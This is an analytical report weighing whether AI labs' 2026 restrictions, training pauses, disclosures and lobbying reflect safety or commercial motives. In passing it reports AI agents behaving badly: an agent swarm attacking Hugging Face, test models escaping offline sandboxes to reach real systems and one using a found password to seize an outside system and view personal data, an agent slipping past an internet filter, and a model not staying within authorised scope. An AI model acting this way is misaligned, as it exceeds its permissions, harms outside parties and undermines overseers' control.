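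Musk's admission gave OpenAI a real reason for distrust, but OpenAI did not say what harm it expected if SpaceX broke the rules again. If SpaceX used OpenAI's models to train a competing one, that would hurt OpenAI's business even if it put no one in danger. In *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), the research firm IDC judged that the withdrawal strengthens Codex and noted that developers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. The decision therefore did little to stop programmers from misusing those models and more to weaken Cursor, which could no longer include them in its own service.

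OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the most its contract allowed, so it evidently saw no urgent danger in the models Cursor already had. OpenAI may have refused to supply Astra because it was concerned about a model with Critical hacking abilities, but a lab protecting its lead would also hold back its best model first.

OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years and had sold Codex for part of that time, so competition between coding tools had not been enough to end the contract. The sale then made Cursor part of a frontier lab owned by Musk, whose lawsuit against OpenAI a judge had dismissed in May. Protection from a competitor and distrust of this particular owner both explain the decision better than fear of dangerous users does, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered. It would help to see how OpenAI reacts when a frontier lab with no record of breaking contracts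 buys one of its customers.

### Measures against copying

A contract does not stop a company that is willing to break it, so labs also try to detect distillation, as Fable 5's classifiers do. The security argument for this is that a distilled copy could have the original model's abilities without its safeguards, and that the developer could not cut off the copy's users.

That argument is weaker for Fable than it would be for Mythos 5. Fable sends risky requests about hacking and biology to Opus 4.8, so a company that copied Fable's answers would collect few of the most dangerous ones and would mainly get general skills such as programming and reasoning. These skills could help a careless developer build a stronger model, but they are also what Anthropic sells. The measure therefore protects Anthropic's revenue at least as much as the public, and a lab with either aim would want it.

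Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, writes in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic's claims about distillation by Chinese companies are not transparent enough to be fully believable. He hypothesizes that labs cannot completely block such copying without making their models much less intelligent, because models that reason at length tend to reveal the reasoning that copiers want. If he is right, the labs tolerate some copying to keep selling a better product. A lab that considered copying a grave security threat would probably accept a weaker product, at least for some customers.

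Others object that the labs are hypocrites. mkotlikov's *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* complains that Anthropic trained its models on the open internet, then treated people who do the same with its outputs as thieves. The complaint raises a fair question about who should profit from published work, but it doesn't reveal the labs' motive, because a lab could be inconsistent about copying and still sincerely fear that copied models will be built carelessly. Records of suspicious accounts would be more useful, especially if they showed what the copiers asked for. A lab worried about security should act fastest against copiers who seek dangerous abilities, while a lab worried about revenue should act fastest against those who take the most valuable ones.

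### Excluding companies by ownership

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms based in places where it does not sell Claude, such as China. The rule applies wherever the subsidiary operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also said they could use Claude to improve their own AI, including through distillation, and compete with American and allied companies.

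Anthropic gave both a security reason and a competitive one, but the rule's scope fits the security reason better. It excludes a Chinese-owned retailer in Singapore that would have paid for access and will never train a frontier model. A lab that wanted only to hold back competitors would have excluded AI developers and kept the retailer. Amodei said in February 2026 that cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. That figure is Anthropic's own, and a company seeking goodwill in Washington might have accepted the same loss.

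In this case, safety and rivalry are partly the same motive. Amodei believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so he would regard keeping a Chinese lab behind as a safety measure even if that lab were careful. This would count as enmity in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. The exclusion is reasonable evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for this belief, but not that the belief is correct.

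### Fable 5's hidden limit on building AI

On 9 June 2026, when Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic disclosed in the 319-page system card that the model would give weaker answers to requests about developing frontier language models. Its examples were building pretraining software, spreading training over many computers and designing chips for machine learning. Users would not be notified, although they were when Fable blocked a request about hacking or biology. According to the original text, which Lambert quotes, Anthropic could rewrite the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or make small changes to its weights.

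Anthropic told the public that the limit existed, but users would not know when it was in force. An engineer could get a deliberately poor answer and assume it was the best the model could do. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

Developers and researchers reacted angrily within hours. Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He asked why Anthropic had not sent these requests to a weaker model, as it did elsewhere, and he thought the measure looked far more like a way to protect its market position than a safety measure. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the claim that labs use safety hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had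 helped lead Anthropic's own work on an AI scientist, said that concentrating these abilities would slow scientific progress. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* also criticises the policy, but notes that Anthropic had described a narrower target than AI research as a whole.

Anthropic apologised the next day and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give API users a reason for each refusal. Its developer account explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, and would flag fewer harmless requests (quoted in ClaudeDevs, *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*). The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop this kind of refusal entirely (*Anthropic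 Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

The explanation is plausible, since Anthropic did warn that the visible version might block more harmless requests. But Anthropic did not add the hidden limit hastily. According to the revised version of its *System Card* (2026), early prototypes had caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, and Anthropic had interviewed Claude models to find out whether they objected to the safeguards. The company had studied the limit's effect on its models with some care and still misjudged how users would feel about it. After the apology, the limit was no longer secret, but Fable still would not give its best help to people building frontier models.

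### Fear of runaway development or protection from competitors

Anthropic said it set the limit because it was worried about speeding up AI development as a whole and about helping other developers build dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. These two concerns are easy to confuse, but they would justify different rules for Anthropic's own staff.

A lab worried about the overall pace of AI development would limit its own researchers too, especially if it had the strongest model. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively for research and engineering before its launch. In one session, the model built tools for an interpretability researcher, ran an experiment on steering another model and reported the results. Anthropic's internal measures indicated that AI was meaningfully speeding up its work, though by much less than a factor of two.

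Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI assistance had made its internal research significantly faster, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It had also built an apparently more powerful model, Model 2, which it did not plan to release, but it was not slowing development broadly, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Jeremy Howard, who had also written about the GPT-2 release, had already objected in June that the leading lab was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. He wrote that the frontier would therefore still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

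Howard's objection is strong against the fear about pace. Anthropic accepted some limits on its own work in November, with the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait. This suggests that the fear was real by then, but Anthropic had limited everyone else five months earlier.

A further difficulty is that Anthropic concluded in its own June risk assessment that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and was not dramatically accelerating its progress. The model would probably not do either for a competitor. A smaller boost to several careless labs might still matter, and Anthropic may have underestimated the danger. METR had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. But that uncertainty is a reason for caution about using the model inside Anthropic as well as outside it.

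The fear of careless competitors fits the staff exemption better. If Anthropic believes that its safeguards are better than other labs', it can consistently use a model that it denies to them. Its case for building first depends on the same belief. But this reasoning implies that a developer with equally good safeguards should also get the full model. Anthropic made such arrangements for other dangerous abilities, offering Mythos 5 to vetted cyberdefenders and planning a similar programme for biologists, but it mentions no such exemption in its description of the limit on AI development. The classifiers respond to the subject of a request, so they treat a careful lab, a careless lab and a university researcher alike.

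There may be practical reasons for that. Vetting competitors would be much harder than vetting a hospital's security team. Anthropic would have to judge its competitors' safety work, which would invite accusations of favouritism, and the competitors might not want to open their records to Anthropic.

A purely commercial motive doesn't fully explain who was affected either. OpenAI and Google have strong models of their own, so their engineers could manage without Fable. The limit probably mattered more to smaller companies and to researchers like Lambert. They threaten Anthropic's revenue less, although some of them work on open models that might one day replace paid ones. Even they could still get answers from Opus 4.8, another good model, so they lost only what Fable would have done better.

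Anthropic says in the system card that the limit also reduces the risk of sabotage. If a Claude model turned out to have harmful aims, it might sabotage research at another lab, where Anthropic could not monitor it well. The limit makes Fable less useful for frontier research, so other labs have less reason to use it for that work. This is a safety benefit, but Anthropic presents it as one of several factors that reduce a risk it already considered very low, so it is unlikely to have been the main reason for the limit.

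The system card also calls the original limit "competitive use safeguards". The name may refer only to the contract clause against building competing models, though critics might read it as an admission that the limit was aimed at competitors. A dated internal proposal would be much better evidence of the motive, particularly if it recorded why Anthropic rejected a vetted exemption or a limit on its own staff.

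Judging by the public evidence, the limit is much better explained by a wish to keep other developers from benefiting from Fable than by a general fear of runaway AI. It is unclear whether Anthropic distrusted those developers' safeguards or wanted to stay ahead of them. The limit affected only about one request in 3,000, so a lab with either motive could impose it while giving up little. Anthropic could make its motive clearer by offering the full model to a competing lab whose safeguards an independent evaluator had approved. It would have good reason to agree to this if it was worried about careless developers, but would probably refuse if it was guarding its lead.

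## Promises to slow down and the pauses of 2026

Limits on competitors don't slow the lab that imposes them. Several labs have also promised to slow down or stop under certain conditions, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own training. Such a promise requires almost nothing of a lab until the conditions arise, so its value depends on whether the lab keeps it then.

### Promises that depend on rivals

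In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

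A lab with no enmity, in the sense of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, would behave like this because it would not mind who built AGI as long as the result was safe. But OpenAI judges whether a rival is close enough to AGI and careful enough to deserve help. It is not publicly known to have invoked the clause, and it could avoid ever helping a rival without breaking its promise by finding that none qualified. The clause also works best when there is one clear leader. In 2026 the leading American labs were rarely more than a few months apart, so OpenAI could argue that there was no single project to assist.

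Seven years later, in April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which lists the safeguards it requires for models with dangerous abilities. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

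There is a reasonable case for this provision if the danger is misuse, but not if the danger is that a model might act without permission. The provision also gives a lab that wants looser rules a reason to adopt them, although the lab would have to announce the change publicly.

Anthropic made the best-known pledge to pause. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised not to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, in the newsletter itbb, points out that the policy only implied a pause, and that Anthropic had reserved the right from the start to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. Few people noticed that clause. One critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

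Anthropic loosened the policy in steps. In October 2024 it replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 protections, after its evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company had promised in 2023 to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. By May 2025 it had published general capability thresholds for Level 4, but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up PDF but had not flagged it in its main list of revisions.

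The people who wrote the 2023 policy were guessing which tests would suit models that did not exist yet, so these revisions don't prove bad faith. But a promise constrains a company only weakly if the company can rewrite it shortly before it applies.

### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the central commitment. The Next Web describes the new version as a promise only to match competitors' safety efforts. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead".

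Gan's race model partly supports Kaplan, since in it one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. But Kaplan's reason is also awkward for Anthropic. Competition made the pledge valuable, because any lab can easily pause when it has no close rivals. Competitors were already moving fast in 2023, and the escape clause is evidence that Anthropic had considered what would happen if they did not follow.

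Other labs copied Anthropic's policy, at least in form. Several published their own frameworks after 2023, which fits the theory of a race to the top. But these rivals could just as easily copy Anthropic's removal of the policy's main commitment, and they can quote Kaplan's reason for it.

The new policy took effect on 24 February, according to Anthropic's page on it. The company's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos the same day. The timing would be damaging if the old policy would have blocked or delayed Mythos, but nobody has shown that it would have. An internal assessment of the model against the old requirements, dated before the change, would settle the question.

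### How labs score on other voluntary commitments

Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded 16 companies on eight commitments the companies had made to the US government starting in 2023. They wrote a scoring rubric for each commitment and looked for public evidence that the company had met it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

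The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so a lab that guarded its weights well without disclosing it would score zero. The commitments also did not include a pause. OpenAI's high score is therefore evidence that it publishes a lot about its safety work, not that it would stop training when stopping was expensive.

SaferAI, which grades how AI developers manage risk, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 within a week of the company's October 2024 policy revision. SaferAI was judging the policy itself and penalised Anthropic for a vaguer promise, though a lab with a vague promise may still behave well. The lower score did the company no visible financial harm, since its valuation was higher each time it loosened the policy, according to itbb.

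### What stopped between July and September

The first large pauses of 2026 followed accidents. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks. The pause covered the reinforcement learning that prepares OpenAI's latest models for deployment. *Path to Astra* adds that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

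Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated report, describes tests in which an error gave internet access to models that should have been offline. Four models reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One found a stored password, used it to take control of an outside organisation's system and viewed somebody's personal data. Anthropic then suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic said in August that the pause lasted several weeks.

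Fortune (2026) observed that the two companies seemed to be competing over which was more attuned to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. More than 1,100 employees of four large AI companies had also signed an open letter asking the government to help build a way to slow frontier development. Executives had several reasons to pause, including fear of another accident and pressure from their staff.

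| Lab | What it stopped in 2026 | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | The July attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks in August; the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, some cybersecurity evaluations | Models reached real systems during tests | Several weeks in the summer |
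| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | An agent got past an internet filter, or earlier probes of government sites | From September, until OpenAI trusted its added safeguards |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | No new date announced in September |
| Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, from November to January |

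Neither summer pause stopped a lab from building stronger models. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, though the pause may have delayed the release by a week or two. Anthropic paused only the kinds of training that looked most dangerous. It finished training the unreleased Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as Axios noted.

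OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use means letting it browse, write and run code or operate other software. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. Both the 20 September incident and the earlier ones may have contributed to the pause.

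This pause is better evidence of caution than most decisions to withhold a model from customers, because it took OpenAI's strongest models away from its own researchers. A lab that wanted only publicity, or only to keep a model from its rivals, would have kept using it internally. Fear of liability could still explain the decision, since agents that break into other people's systems expose a company to lawsuits even when it runs them only internally. OpenAI also decided which models counted as its most capable, and outsiders could not see how many experiments continued with slightly weaker ones.

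In the same month, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) likewise attributes the decision to poor results in safety evaluations.

Holding the model back was expensive for OpenAI, which had fallen behind and could have used a new product. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and about a month later Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it clearly the best model on offer. A shortage of chips is a poor explanation for the decision, since the problem OpenAI found was in the model's behaviour. But an agent that ignores its instructions is also a bad product, and customers who had read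 about Hugging Face would have been wary of it. Safety and commercial quality would both have led OpenAI to shelve the model. Test results and sales forecasts from before the decision might show whether a version good enough for customers had still failed on safety.

### How fast Anthropic was moving

On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. METR's staff were already at his company, using its data to measure the pace of improvement. They worked there from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November.

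METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and checkable results, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

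The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score of Anthropic's best models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

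METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it was much less sure of that. Part of the evidence came from about 15 interviews and informal Slack polls. Staff with access to the strongest internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. An engineer who writes code in a tenth of the time may still have to wait days for an experiment to run.

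The doubling could be an overestimate or an underestimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at messier work. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But further automation of research could speed up progress again. METR found no major obstacle that would prevent further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

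Customers might see little of this improvement. Tech Trenches, whose author uses coding agents daily, complains that several Claude models released in this period followed instructions poorly or invented details. This is compatible with METR's finding, since a model can improve quickly on well-specified tests and still disappoint someone whose code and instructions are loosely specified.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the roughly 100-page report METR submitted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the material was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He thus openly gave both a business and a safety reason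 for keeping the same material secret, as OpenAI had when it withheld GPT-4's design. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its May review of the previous report, METR (2026) had objected that a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions provided little evidence about risk, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. Anthropic's 2026 policy relies on such reports, whereas the older policy relied on a pledge to pause. An error that understates the danger therefore helps the company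 continue development, whether or not the error is intentional.

None of this proves that Anthropic broke a promise to slow down. In September Amodei had called for governments and companies to agree on a slower pace, and the only step Anthropic took on its own was admitting embedded evaluators. Most of the acceleration METR measured also came before his essay. It is less clear whether the company has reached a limit in its own policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, it had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised an analysis, in the following weeks, of where Anthropic stood against its policy. If the company agrees with Cotra, its next steps will show how much the policy still constrains it.

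### One delay, described to investors and to the public

Before listing its shares, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus, which describes a company's finances and risks to investors. It filed a confidential draft on 1 June, the public version on 26 October and an amended one on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. The public version disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by over a month. Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay that Amodei announced in his essay on 30 November, which is very likely because the descriptions match closely. If so, Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before the essay appeared.

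| | Prospectus, 26 October | Amodei's essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More than a month | At least six weeks, longer if safety work is unsatisfactory |
| Purpose | Protecting weights and intellectual property from theft | Protecting weights and improving alignment |
| Place in the document | A list of risks to the business | A list of voluntary safety steps |
| Stated cost | Later revenue, a weaker position against competitors | A substantial loss of time in a close race |

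These accounts are compatible. A company's lawyers list anything that might reduce its income, so listing the delay as a risk is not evidence that executives privately regretted it. The listing does make the delay easier to believe, because Anthropic could face legal action over a false statement in a prospectus. It also slightly weakens the theory that Anthropic arranged the delay for publicity, since the company first disclosed it among about 94 pages of risk factors. However, Anthropic gave the same decision much more prominence a month later.

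Amodei's essay gave two purposes for the six weeks, stronger protection against theft and work on alignment, but did not say how much time went to each. Protection against theft keeps weights away from criminals and hostile states, and it also protects the property on which Anthropic's sales depend. A company with no interest in safety might postpone a training run for that reason if it feared that a thief would get the result. Alignment work is less obviously commercial, although customers also want models that follow instructions.

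The two documents also treat pacing differently. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but thought the whole industry had to do the rest of pacing together. He also concludes that Anthropic's business plan depends on "closing the loop", meaning that AI builds better AI, and that the company told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed at this. A month later, Amodei asked for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human guidance. These positions could be consistent, since a company can want its AI to do most of the research while people stay in charge. Still, an investor who read only the prospectus would have expected Anthropic to move faster than a legislator who read only the essay would.

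By his own standard, Amodei then did more than the prospectus had promised. The February policy did not require Anthropic to pause unless it had a significant lead, and he described a race in which American labs rarely have one. Anthropic's longest publicly known delay in training a model came after it had dropped its pledge to pause. Critics who treated the end of the pledge as the end of all restraint were wrong, though the company now decides case by case and can end a delay as freely as it starts one.

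### What the six weeks cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and METR's figures can be used to estimate how much progress that represents. If Anthropic improves its models at 1.9 times its rate before October 2025, stopping completely for six weeks would lose about as much progress as it made in 11 weeks at the old rate. Over the previous year, the acceleration had gained the company about 47 extra weeks of progress at the old rate, so a complete stop would have given back roughly a quarter of that gain. The true share is lower because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research.

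More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and the company warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". But a six-week delay would lose only the extra revenue that the new model would have earned, plus the revenue from any customers who leave, because the rest keep paying for existing models. Most of that loss would fall in 2027, after the model was due to go on sale.

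Anthropic's products for 2026 were not affected. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing, and Opus 5.5 seven weeks before those two models. It could also afford to wait, since it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

The delay may even have helped Anthropic commercially. A large pretraining run occupies chips that could otherwise serve customers, and Anthropic had a popular new model to sell. It had also committed to many of its cloud contracts "regardless of actual usage", so it would have had to pay for those chips even if they sat idle. If Anthropic used them to serve paying customers or refine existing models, it recovered part of the cost. Nobody outside the company has shown that this happened. Comparing a capacity plan from before October with the usage records for November and December would show whether Anthropic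 redirected the chips.

Reassigning staff was a clearer sacrifice, though a modest one. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the more than 100 people it moved to security and alignment were about 2% of its workforce, though perhaps a larger share of its most skilled researchers. Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that dozens of specialists had moved in earlier months, and that the company claimed to have found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Work on that scale seems more than a gesture, but the number of problems means little unless we know how many were serious.

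An unplanned delay could look the same from outside. Pretraining runs depend on chips, data and software that may not be ready on time, and a company that was going to miss November anyway would lose nothing by giving a safety reason. The October disclosure makes it less likely that Amodei invented the explanation after the date had passed, but engineers may already have expected a delay. METR had access until 29 October to Anthropic's training compute data and its forecasts for a future model, so METR's staff may know whether a November start was realistic.

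### The 14-day wait

As a second voluntary step, Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build stronger ones. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the rule experimental and a small first step towards a speed limit.

How much this slows Anthropic depends on how often it finishes a model. It completed three between July and October. Had the rule applied to all of them, its researchers would have gone without the newest model for 14 days each time, or 42 days in total, about a third of that period. They could still have used the previous model, so they would have lost only the improvement from one model to the next. Some of the 14 days would probably overlap with tests the company would run before wide internal use anyway.

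The exemption is a weak point because Anthropic decides how to classify research that could make a model both safer and more capable, such as a better way of detecting errors in its reasoning. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei does not say anyone will check compliance or publish a log of the jobs that used the new model. The blog also cites against him his own warning that nobody should rely on big technology companies to regulate themselves. He wrote this to argue for legislation, but it applies equally well to his own experiment. An embedded evaluator with access to job records could check compliance fairly easily and could also judge borderline cases.

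The wait is still a useful sign of what Anthropic fears, because it limits the company's own use of its models and does nothing to keep them from competitors. In June, by contrast, Anthropic restricted Fable 5's help with AI development but left its own researchers free to use the stronger Mythos 5 for the same work. A lab that wanted only to protect its lead would have no reason to add the November rule except good publicity, though that could be enough for such a short delay of 14 days.

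### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on the day of the essay, up 15.9%. Some critics see the rise as a reward for announcing caution. Tech Trenches, which is also critical of the company, explains that this is hard to establish because MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of the delay.

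The timing within the day fits that explanation at least as well. According to the blog, the shares were up about 7% in the morning when the delay became news, so more than half of the final rise came after the headlines. Profile.ru reported a gain of 11.4% shortly after 1 p.m. in New York. Investors usually react to a short announcement within minutes, whereas index funds tend to buy near the close. However, traders knew about the inclusion in advance, and some would have bought earlier to sell to the funds. OpenAI also published its call for limits on superintelligence that day, which investors may have read as a sign of less intense competition.

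The shares were also very volatile. They fell to $73.85 on 25 November, according to Profile.ru, and were at $91.88 before the rise on 30 November, according to Associated Press figures. That is a 24% gain in a few days, before the essay appeared. The Russian outlet's low needs confirmation, since it also reports a larger sum raised in the listing than the Associated Press does. If the low is roughly right, a 15.9% move was not unusual for this stock.

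Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large rise after the announcement was 60% likely if Anthropic delayed the run to please investors and 50% likely if it did so for safety. The likelihood ratio would be 1.2, so an observer who thought the investor theory 50% likely would raise that only to about 55%. Index buying would make the update even smaller, because it would make a rise more likely under both theories and push the ratio closer to 1.

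### What outsiders can verify

Anyone can confirm that Anthropic removed the pledge by comparing versions of its scaling policy. Product launches, share prices and the text of the prospectus are equally easy to check. The prospectus also gives outsiders some assurance that Anthropic postponed something, because misleading investors carries legal risk.

Outsiders cannot confirm the original November date, see whether pretraining begins in January, or observe the 14-day wait. They also cannot tell when OpenAI resumed all the work it paused in September, or how strictly it defined its most capable models. They can partly check METR's estimate, because METR published its main result and its uncertainty, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the evidence that Anthropic removed.

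Labs could easily close several of these gaps. Before each large run, a lab could give an embedded evaluator its planned start date and the conditions that would postpone it, and the evaluator could later report whether the lab had kept to them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent computing capacity to Anthropic, so they may also be able to tell from how it is used whether a large run has begun. However, Google and Amazon own Anthropic shares, which makes their reports less credible.

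Amodei promised to extend the delay if progress on safety by January did not satisfy him, but he did not publish what would satisfy him. If Anthropic wrote down its requirements in November, an evaluator inside the company will soon be able to test the promise by comparing them with the state of its security and alignment work on the day pretraining begins. Without written requirements, almost any result could count as satisfactory.

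## Lobbying for rules and the charge of regulatory capture

A lab can end its own pause whenever it likes, but it would have to obey a law. Amodei has argued for laws since 2023, and OpenAI has at times done the same. Some critics trust these requests even less than the pauses. They accuse the labs of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. On this view, leading labs warn of danger in order to get rules that they can afford to follow but smaller firms and open-weight developers cannot.

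If a law required audits and reports that cost each developer $20 million a year (an invented figure), a start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would spend 20% of it on them. Anthropic, which took in almost $17 billion in one quarter of 2026, would spend about 0.03% of its annual revenue. A law that required developers to withdraw dangerous models would be a further problem for open-weight developers, because they cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

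### The accusers and their evidence

David Sacks made the best-known accusation in October 2025, when he was President Trump's adviser on AI. He wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and he blamed the company for a rush of state rules that he said were hurting start-ups. In August 2026 he complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That answers the claim that rules would ruin the industry, but it doesn't answer the charge of regulatory capture, because an industry can thrive even if rules leave only a few large firms in it.

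Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more worried about what regulation would do to open models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude, and a US senator called for urgent regulation. LeCun told the senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were scaring everyone with dubious studies so that open models would be "regulated out of existence". Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller AI company Cohere, had said in 2023 that existential risk was not a productive subject for public policy. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) cites Gomez when describing the charge that the labs' latest proposals would protect them from smaller rivals.

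All three men have interests of their own. Sacks invests in technology companies, Meta was giving away model weights while LeCun worked there, and Gomez competes with the labs he criticises. Opponents of regulation also spend heavily on politics. Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections, although it later took back $25 million.

The critics' evidence is mostly that the labs' warnings coincide with their commercial interests. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American labs called for slower development just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting their prices. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. But the calls also followed the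 Hugging Face attack, so the timing is consistent with alarm about safety as well as competition, and Loke thinks the companies feel both.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

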